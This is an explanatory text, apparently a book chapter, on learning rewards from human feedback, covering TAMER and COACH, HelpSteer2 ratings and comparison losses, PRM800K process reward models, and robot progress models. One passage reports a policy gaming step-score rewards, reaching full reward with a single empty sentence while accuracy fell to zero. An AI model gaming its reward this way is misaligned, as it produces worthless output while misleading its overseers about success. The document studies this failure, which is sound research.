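If trainers give advantages as feedback and the designer uses TAMER, praise can make an agent stop doing the right thing. Suppose a robot has learned from many quick presses to expect a signal of 6 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer, who now expects this, gives only +1. TAMER treats 1 as the correct value for staying still. An update halfway toward 1 lowers the prediction from 6 to 3.5, which is below 4, so the robot moves forward. COACH would have made staying still more likely, because it reinforces an action after any positive signal.

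MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure consistently on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest, and tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, so these results do not show how the two methods would compare if ordinary users did the training.

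COACH can fail if trainers give fixed marks instead of judging by advantage. Suppose a trainer always gives 1 for an acceptable action and 3 for the best one, and the agent currently chooses the acceptable action 95% of the time. The advantages are −0.1 and 1.9, so a trainer who judged by advantage would mildly discourage the acceptable action, but the mark of 1 encourages it. The average update still favours the best action, because a rare choice causes a much larger update than a common one. But the agent has a 36% chance of never trying the best action in 20 moves, and each mark of 1 makes it less likely to try. The TurtleBot used a variant that changes the preference for the chosen action directly. With this variant, the acceptable action would gain 0.95 per move on average and the best one only 0.15.

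Engineers could also treat the signals as an ordinary reward and maximise their sum. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this often led agents to repeat a cycle of praised actions. Knox and colleagues later found the same problem when they used a learned advantage as a reward. TAMER avoids these loops by looking only one action ahead.

Later work kept both interpretations of the feedback but replaced the hand-made features with neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to states with many dimensions, such as images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH and compared the result with Deep TAMER and the original COACH in Minecraft.

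### Five ratings for every answer in HelpSteer2

People who rate chatbot answers usually judge finished text and do not watch the model learn, which removes one reason for their standards to shift. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for 21,362 answers, with two answers to each prompt. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

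The reward model is a language model with five outputs instead of one. Training minimises the squared difference between each output and the corresponding average rating. Christiano and colleagues found that squared error worked badly on robot tasks where the rewards varied widely in size, but here every target lies between 0 and 4.

Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so the researchers combined three of the outputs:

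$$r = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

An answer rated 3, 4 and 4 scores 6.95, and one rated 4, 3 and 4 scores 6.80, so a point of correctness is worth slightly more than a point of helpfulness. This is a weighted sum like Sadigh's, but the features are predicted ratings, and the researchers chose the weights that best separated good from bad answers to the prompts in RewardBench instead of fitting them to people's comparisons. The choice of weights may matter less than it seems, because helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the same data without fixed weights, treating different combinations of the attributes as different targets and measuring how well a model can be steered towards each one.

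Wang and colleagues argue that separate ratings help reduce the preference for longer answers, because a model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to separate length from quality. In their data, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06.

Ratings also remove the arbitrary constant that each prompt has in a Bradley–Terry model. In principle, a predicted 4 on one prompt is better than a predicted 2 on another, so engineers can discard every answer below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't work for Bradley–Terry scores. One model trained on comparisons of the same answers gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

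A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer data. Both datasets contain ratings of the same five attributes, but HelpSteer had only one rater per answer, and its answers came from a single, weaker model. The same network scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, a large set of comparisons released by Anthropic. Data quality therefore made a larger difference than the choice between ratings and comparisons, so the two forms are hard to compare across datasets.

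### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

For a fairer test, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers. After rating both answers to a prompt, raters stated which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because those judgements were too far apart and another 22% because the average rounded to zero.

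The strength of preference correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that the five-point scale is too coarse to record.

All the reward models in the test started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench. The next part explains "margin" and "scaled", two ways of using the strength of preference.

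| What the model learned from | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the plain loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the margin loss | 93.0 |
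| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on comparisons scored 0.3 points apart, which would be about nine of the 2,985 test cases if all counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the feedback matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. The highest score came from training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

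The two forms were not perfectly matched, since the comparison models trained on 6,766 pairs while the ratings covered about 10,000. The researchers also used RewardBench to pick the best saved version of each model and to set the weights of the five attributes, so all the scores are somewhat too high and the small differences between them are unreliable.

Engineers can also turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that this worked less well than collecting real comparisons. Pairs with equal ratings have no winner under this method, even though raters often preferred one of the answers.

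### How much better one answer is

The plain Bradley–Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. If the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by a gap $\Delta$, and the rater gave a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, there are two common ways to include the strength:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Meta introduced the margin loss with its language model Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss. The table shows how the two losses differ.

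| Score gap | Strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With a gap of 1 and a strength of 1, the margin loss is 0.69. The plain loss has the same value when two answers score equally, so training keeps pushing the scores apart as if they were still equal. For a strong preference, the margin loss becomes small only when the gap is large. The scaled loss instead counts a strong preference as three slight ones, without requiring any particular gap. The model therefore learns more from clear cases and is penalised heavily for getting them wrong. Wang and colleagues add that raters make fewer mistakes on such pairs, which should make the scaled loss less sensitive to errors.

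Counting strong preferences several times can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly better than B and 40 find B much better than A. The plain loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, because A has more votes. The scaled loss counts each "much better" three times, which gives B a weight of 120 against A's 60, so it is lowest when B's reward is 0.69 higher. This is an improvement if one person's "much better" is worth three other people's "slightly better". Wang and colleagues avoided such conflicts by averaging the judgements of each pair before training.

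Both formulas also leave out part of the rater's answer. "Slightly better" means the gap is above zero but not large. However, the plain, margin and scaled losses all keep falling as the gap grows, so none of them penalises a model for making the gap too large.

### Ties and ordinal models

An *ordinal model* uses both halves of that information. It assumes that the rater perceives the gap with some noise and reports the range into which it falls. For example, "slightly better" might cover perceived gaps from 0 to 1, "better" those from 1 to 2 and "much better" those above 2. With logistic noise, the probability that the perceived gap exceeds a threshold $c$ is $\sigma(\Delta - c)$, so the probability of "slightly better" is

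$$\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\Delta - 1).$$

At a true gap of 1, the rater says "slightly better" 23% of the time, "better" 23% and "much better" 27%, and prefers the other answer the remaining 27% of the time. The probability of "slightly better" is highest at a gap of 0.5 and falls on either side, so a model that makes the gap too large now has a higher loss. The margin loss is the loss for the statement "A is better by at least $m$", so it lacks the upper limit that this formula includes.

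The same scheme can represent a tie as a range around zero. Bıyık and colleagues modelled the answer "about equal" this way, with thresholds at $\delta$ and $-\delta$. HelpSteer2-Preference instead had no option for calling two answers equally good, because the researchers wanted raters to look closely at small differences. The instructions told raters to prefer the shorter answer if the two were tied in every other respect.

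A forced choice between near-equal answers may reveal little about their quality. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference called the answer they saw second "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first one in 14.8%. The second answers may have come from stronger models more often, or the raters may have favoured whichever answer they read last. Averaging also brought ties back, since the mean of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to zero. HelpSteer2-Preference removed these pairs as unreliable. But an even split among raters is evidence that the two scores should be close, and removing such pairs leaves that evidence out of the training data. Christiano and colleagues kept it by counting a tie as half a vote for each clip.

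An ordinal model can also apply to single answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The model then predicts that A beats B with the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_B(s').$$

Here is an example with a scale of three ratings.

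| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A has the higher rating with probability 0.57, B with probability 0.13, and the two are equal with probability 0.30. Unlike a single score, the spread of probability across ratings can show uncertainty. For example, most of the probability can be on 1 and 3 for an answer that divides raters, but on 2 for an answer that everyone finds mediocre.

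The formula does not count equal ratings as a win. If a rater chose A, training can therefore always reduce the loss by moving A's probability towards the top of the scale and B's towards the bottom, even if both answers are good. Comparisons alone do not give the ratings an absolute meaning. To fix this, the paper labels some answers as good, normal or bad and trains the model to keep their probability within the matching part of the scale.

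These labels raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When RewardBench was included, three of the four models did slightly worse with the labels. The paper also reports averages without RewardBench because some models' training data may contain its test cases. Without the labels, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5 on the three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained by DeepSeek. The two models differ in more than their functional form, so the ordinal formula may not be the reason for the gap.

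### Whether a 3 always means the same thing

All these methods assume that a given number means the same thing across raters and over time. TAMER, for example, treats a +1 given yesterday as equal to a +1 given today. Squared error also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal models don't assume equal steps, but in their usual form they still use the same thresholds for every rater. The five-level progress scores used by some robot reward models also raise the question of whether raters use the scale consistently.

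The HelpSteer2 data show how much work it takes to get raters to agree. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Attribute | At first | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | In the final data |
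|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Part of the improvement came from selection. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings of each answer and removed raters who often disagreed with others, discarding about half of all ratings. They acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal taste rather than misunderstanding. The remaining ratings therefore mean roughly the same thing across raters partly because raters who used the scale differently were removed.

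Comparisons that include a strength of preference also have this problem. The raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.49, almost the same as the first helpfulness ratings. The kappa rose to 0.88 only after similar filtering. It counts disagreement about strength as well as direction, so raters may have agreed more on which answer was better.

Comparisons have an advantage when raters differ in strictness. Suppose answer A deserves a 3 and answer B a 2, but a strict rater gives A a 2 and a lenient one gives B a 3. The ratings then put B ahead. If each person rates both answers, the strict rater gives 2 and 1 and the lenient one gives 4 and 3, so both put A ahead by one point. HelpSteer2 used this design, with raters scoring both answers to a prompt one after the other. But the design does not correct for differences in strictness between prompts, and Wang and colleagues see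 comparing answers across prompts as one of the main benefits of ratings. It may make ratings less comparable across prompts, because an ordinary answer can look good next to a poor one.

There is less evidence about whether a rater's standards change over time. In the experiment with the virtual dog, groups that had seen different earlier behaviour gave opposite feedback, on average, to the same step. But each person saw only one kind of earlier behaviour, so the study did not test whether anyone's own standards changed. A chatbot rater who has read many excellent answers might become stricter, but neither HelpSteer2 paper reports a test in which raters scored the same answer again later.

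A reward model could instead estimate separate thresholds for each rater, so that a strict rater's 2 and a lenient rater's 3 can represent the same quality. This works best when many raters have scored the same answers. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people gave ratings and seldom rated the same set of answers, so it would be hard to tell a strict rater from one who happened to receive poor answers.

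## A score for each step of a solution in PRM800K

A rating or comparison of a whole answer does not show where a long solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore asked raters to mark each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a set of challenging mathematics questions. They released about 800,000 of these marks as PRM800K and used them to train a *process reward model*, which scores every step. For comparison, they trained an *outcome reward model*, which learns only from whether the final answer is correct.

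### Marks up to the first error

A version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to put each step on a new line, wrote the solutions. Raters marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. In a solution to $3x + 5 = 20$, "we need to find $x$" is neutral, "so $3x = 15$" is positive and "so $x = 45$" is negative. Raters knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step.

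The reward model reads the problem and the solution, and predicts the mark at the end of each step. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, and $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss in the two-class form that Lambert gives is

$$-\sum_t \big[y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

If the model gives the three steps above probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.92, nearly all of it from the incorrect third step. The link function is again logistic, but it applies to one step's score instead of the difference between two scores. Scores for different problems can therefore be compared, as with ratings.

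### Choosing which solutions to label

The unfiltered dataset has 1,085,590 marks on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality checks and unfinished tasks leaves about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify for the main phase, raters had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

Lightman and colleagues ranked new solutions with their current reward model and showed raters the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer, because labelling obvious errors improves the model little. The model must have scored at least one wrong step too highly in each of these solutions. They did this for ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

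Repeating the project without this selection would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large process reward model in place of the human raters to label data for smaller reward models. They estimated that selecting convincing wrong answers made the labels 2.6 times as efficient. In this test, retraining the selecting model along the way, as they had done when using human raters, was unstable and brought no improvement.

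### Results against final answers and majority voting

The researchers tested the reward models with best-of-n sampling and checked the final answer of each selected solution. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, picks the most common final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first on 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions per problem, and then on 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions, with 100 solutions per question.

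| Method | MATH | Recent examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Majority voting | 69.6 | 61.3 |

The process reward model's lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as this number rose, which is a mild case of over-optimisation.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, the outcome model on about ten times as many, so the researchers also trained small models on identical solutions, again with the large model as the labeller. Step marks worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size, partly because checking final answers gives credit to solutions that are right by luck. When the large model provided the outcome labels, rejecting any solution with a step it considered wrong, they worked better than final-answer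 checks but not as well as step marks.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of locating errors. Suppose 95% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that one more is wrong provides 0.07 bits of information, while learning which of its ten steps contains the first error can provide another 3.3. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar final performance for both kinds of supervision on school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues attribute this result to the smaller amount of step-level data. In their own experiments, they only selected among finished solutions and did not train a policy on the step scores.

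### Turning step scores into one score

The researchers ranked solutions by scoring each one on the probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the step probabilities. An alternative is to use the lowest step probability as the score.

| Step probabilities | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores gives longer solutions lower scores, which is partly justified. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong when all earlier steps are correct, a ten-step solution contains an error about 40% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution when the error rate is constant. But multiplying also compounds any underestimates in the step scores. If the model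 gives each step 0.95 when steps are actually correct 99.5% of the time, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 instead of 0.95.

The minimum has a different problem, because it depends on where the steps begin and end. If an author splits a step with a probability of 0.90 into two that each have 0.95, the argument is the same and the product stays at 0.90, but the minimum rises.

Using the product or the minimum of the step scores made little difference on MATH. When neutral steps counted as correct, the solve rate was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, the rates were 77.4% and 77.8%, respectively.

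*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a policy with the logarithm of each step's probability as that step's reward. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. The first solution in the table gets −0.01, −0.05 and −0.51, which add up to −0.57, and $e^{-0.57}$ is about 0.56. This turns the product rule into a partial return, but the rewards can never be positive, so a policy can raise its return by writing fewer steps.

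Lambert also lists the average step score and a weighted sum that favours later steps. An average can hide a fatal error, since nine steps of 0.99 and one of 0.01 average 0.89. The right way to combine step scores depends on what they predict. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum score for a model trained to find the first error, but only the last score for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success, because that estimate already accounts for the earlier steps.

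### What the marks assume

PRM800K relies on solutions having natural steps, so Lightman and colleagues trained the generator to write one step per line. The method is harder to apply to an essay, where a paragraph may be weak only because of what the other paragraphs say.

The model must also score each step without seeing later steps, which works for arithmetic but less well for strategy. For example, a solution might begin by trying $x = 4$. This is a sensible step if the next line checks the guess, but a bad one if the next line treats it as proved. Whether a step makes progress can also depend on what follows. Raters had some help with these judgments because they knew the correct answer.

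Stopping at the first error ignores the later steps, so a solution that states $7 \times 8 = 54$ and corrects this on the next line counts as wrong, just like one that never corrects it. With the product rule, one probability close to zero also keeps the final score low, however good the later steps are. Lightman and colleagues stopped there partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and the cost of both kinds of label similar.

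Outside mathematics, a step can be hard to judge for other reasons. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that look up documents while answering a question, where a step needs both valid reasoning and support from the retrieved passages. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an AI agent takes actions, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

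### Replacing human step marks

Human marks are expensive, so most later projects generate step labels automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods. Math-Shepherd has a language model continue a partial solution several times, then estimates the quality of the partial solution's last step from the correctness of the resulting answers. OmegaPRM uses tree search to do this more efficiently at scale. LeanPRM itself gets step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that reads only ordinary mathematical prose.

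Sampling continuations changes what the label means. Suppose a language model continues each of two partial solutions eight times.

| Last step | Correct? | Continuations that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A valid substitution that makes the problem harder | Yes | 1 of 8 |
| A slip that the language model usually notices | No | 6 of 8 |

A rater would reject only the second step, but scoring by sampled continuations gives it the higher score. The sampled label estimates a value, which depends on the model that generates the continuations. A stronger model might complete the first solution correctly every time.

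*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from sampled continuations usually produced worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model used as a judge. Its method combines sampling with such a judge. *R-PRM* (2025) also describes sampled labels as computationally demanding, biased and noisy, and describes the shortage of good step-level data as unsolved.

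### How reliable step scores are

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, on problems up to olympiad level. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, contrasts it with PRMBench, which also labels the type of error. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), researchers using ProcessBench found that existing process reward models generalised poorly to harder problems and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Newer models have done better. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, lists a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels that scores 87.3 out of 100 on the school arithmetic in ProcessBench and 71.1 on its hardest set.

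It is easier for a reward model to find errors in a fixed set of solutions than to provide a safe target for training. Tiwari and colleagues tested two openly available 7-billion-parameter process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They changed the solution or the question and measured the average change in the score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
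| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models were correctly insensitive to changes of wording, but Skywork's score barely fell when the reasoning contained an unfounded assumption. Qwen penalised some of these solutions heavily and left others with high scores, a difference that its average does not show. The small drop in score without a question is weaker evidence of a fault, since a calculation can be correct whatever the question was.

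The researchers then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on difficult competition problems, using only step scores as the reward. With a smaller Skywork model as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the resulting solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part came from style. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, as the policy learned to write only a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

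That sentence contains no error, so a score based on the worst step does not penalise it. PRM800K's distinction between neutral and positive marks could in principle identify such empty text, but Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct. Counting them this way did little harm when the reward model was used to choose among complete solutions. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the policy was also small for such hard problems, so it produced few correct solutions that the reward could reinforce.

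Checking the final answer as well can limit this kind of failure. In a 2025 post about their method PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues compared step scores, checked answers and a combination of the two as rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 48.3% across five benchmarks when trained with either step scores or checked answers alone (the post gives 49.3% for step scores, but its five figures average 48.3%). It averaged 53.3% with the combination, though nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for each reward alone. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying naively on process reward models as the main training reward.

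Another precaution is to lower scores that the model is unsure of. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to predict a step's probability of being correct, $\mu$, together with a number $\kappa$ that is higher when the prediction is more reliable. The adjusted score is

$$\mu - 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A step with $\mu = 0.9$ scores 0.885 if $\kappa = 99$, but 0.825 if $\kappa = 3$. The adjustment can't correct the score of a wrong step to which the model gives a high $\mu$ and a high $\kappa$.

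### Coherent scores for partial answers

Ordinary reward models for chatbots also produce a number at every token, but training uses only the last one. The earlier numbers are mostly noise. Nikulkov, at Meta, showed that engineers can make them meaningful without any step labels, by training the score at each token to predict the final score. The method, called temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the penalties are proportional to

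$$\sum_k (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k (r_k - r_{k+1})^2.$$

Training adjusts only $r_k$ in each term and treats the later score as fixed, so partial scores move towards the final score but the final score doesn't move towards them. If half the answers with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and the other half with 0, the first penalty is lowest when the opening scores 1, the average. The partial score is therefore a value, meaning an expected final score, and the two penalties have the same form as two standard losses for learning value functions.

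The table shows how often the reward models ranked two answers correctly from the first half of each and from the full text.

| Starting model | First half, ordinary | First half, coherent | Full text, ordinary | Full text, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

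The larger models became much more accurate on half-answers, and their accuracy on full answers barely fell. An accuracy of 88.9% is possible only if the better answer in this dataset can usually be identified early, which may not be true of long proofs.

The change in score from one token to the next estimates that token's advantage. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. A process reward model that stops at the first error cannot show this recovery. The changes also add up to the final score regardless of the number of steps, so they avoid the penalty that a product of step scores places on longer answers.

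Coherent scores are still much worse than step labels at finding mathematical errors. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on final-answer labels averaged 44.9, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The difference in size may account for part of the gap. A value also measures something different from a step mark, since an incorrect step can have a high value if the policy is likely to recover.

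The expected final score depends on which policy finishes the answer. During reward model training, the continuations come from a fixed dataset, while a value function in reinforcement learning is normally updated as the policy changes. Nikulkov still found that a coherent reward model could serve as the value function without further training. This reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while reward model scores stayed similar. In a variant that trained a small add-on for the value function, a language model judge chose the resulting policy's answers 33.7% of the time and those from standard training 34.3%.

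## Task progress read from video in RoboReward and Robometer

A robot that learns by trial and error in the real world needs a reward for each attempt. Usually a person watches and scores each attempt, or an engineer writes a reward formula for that one task. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained vision-language models to give the reward instead. Such a model takes a video and an instruction, such as "place the mug in the sink", and returns a number for the robot's progress on the task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5, while *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) scores every frame between 0 and 1.

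Raters supply only a small part of the labels for these models. Most come from other AI models, or from the assumption that a successful demonstration gets steadily closer to its goal. The central assumption is therefore more about how demonstrators spend their time than about how raters choose between two clips.

### From image matching to trained progress models

The simplest methods use existing models without further training. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. Some measure how well the camera image matches the text of the instruction. GVL shuffles the frames of a video and asks a vision-language model to estimate the progress in each, so the model can't rely on their order. TOPReward asks a model whether the video completes the task and uses the probability of the word "true" as the reward. These methods need no labels,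 but Zhang and colleagues regard their scores as a rough guide to meaning that often needs rescaling before it can serve as a reward. Other systems, including RoboReward and Robometer, train the model specifically to judge progress.

The survey also sorts the methods by what they return. The three main outputs are a score for a state, a change between two states, and a ranking, though some methods return a reward function written as code. Suppose a robot lifts a cup towards a shelf, which raises its progress from 0.2 to 0.5, and then puts the cup back.

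| Output | Result for the three states |
|---|---|
| Score per state | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Change between states | +0.3, −0.3 |
| Ranking | The second state beats the first and the third |

Whether the reward is the progress score or the change in that score affects what a policy learns. If the reward is the score, the robot earns something at every step, even while it stands still. If the reward is the change, lifting the cup and putting it back earns nothing overall, however often the robot repeats it. However, small errors in the changes can add up. A model that overestimates each change by 0.01 will overestimate total progress by 0.5 after 50 steps.

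VLAC, a model from 2025, predicts the change in task progress between two frames as a number from −1 to 1. RL-VLM-F uses a vision-language model to choose which of two images shows the goal better achieved, then fits a scalar reward to these choices, much as earlier methods fitted one to raters' comparisons of clips.

### Five levels for a whole attempt

RoboReward scores the final state of an attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several smaller ones, 4 means the attempt misses a single minor requirement, and 5 means it meets them all. The robot's path to the final state doesn't affect the score, so a robot that swings the mug past someone's face on the way to the sink can still score 5.

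Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a vision-language model to predict three kinds of reward from videos of complete attempts: success or failure, progress as a continuous number from 0 to 1, and the same progress in five levels. The simulator supplied all the labels. They then used each learned reward to improve a policy on three tasks, with three runs per task.

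Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, but the learned success reward did clearly worse. The simulator's signal was also binary, so a binary reward is enough if it is correct, but a correct one was hard to learn. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress is easier to learn in a way that helps the policy. This may be partly because mistakes about progress are smaller, though the experiment did not test this. If a model mistakes a near miss for a success, a binary reward is wrong by its whole range, while a five-level reward that gives 5 instead of 4 is wrong by a quarter of its range.

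Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, found a similar order. They trained separate models to compare the current frame with an earlier one, to estimate progress in eleven levels, and to judge whether the task was complete. In simulated manipulation tasks, training with each of the three improved the starting policy, and the progress model helped most. That model also had more trainable parts than the other two, so its type of output may not be the only reason it did better.

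The continuous and five-level rewards performed about equally well in Robomimic. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because they expected people to apply them more consistently. No person gave scores in this experiment, so it does not test that expectation.

They also tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. They trained policies with the untrained five-level model and with versions from several stages of its training. They measured accuracy by *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted and correct levels, so a model that always predicts 4 when the correct level is 5 has an error of 1. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

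This supports checking reward models on recorded videos before using them on a robot, but all the models in the test were versions of the same network. Different kinds of mistake can also produce the same average error. For example, a model that scores every attempt one level too low has an average error of 1, and so does a model that is right three times in four and otherwise gives a 5 to a complete failure that deserves a 1. The first model still ranks the attempts correctly, but the second rewards the robot for failing.

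### Failures made from successes

Robot datasets contain mostly successful attempts, because researchers collect them to train policies by imitation. RoboReward draws mainly on Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million demonstrations. Lee and colleagues gave a score of 5 to every demonstration they used. A reward model trained only on these could fit the data by always predicting 5, so the team made failure examples from the successful ones in two ways.

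One way is to keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions for which the correct scores would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. A smaller language model, Qwen3, writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejects sets of instructions whose scores don't match the video.

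The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video at an early, middle or late point, so that it shows a robot that has started the task but not finished it. GPT-5 mini also checks the scores for these shortened videos.

Real failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five levels. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about 16%.

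The table shows the average error of a 4-billion-parameter model after training on different parts of this data.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without the cut videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |

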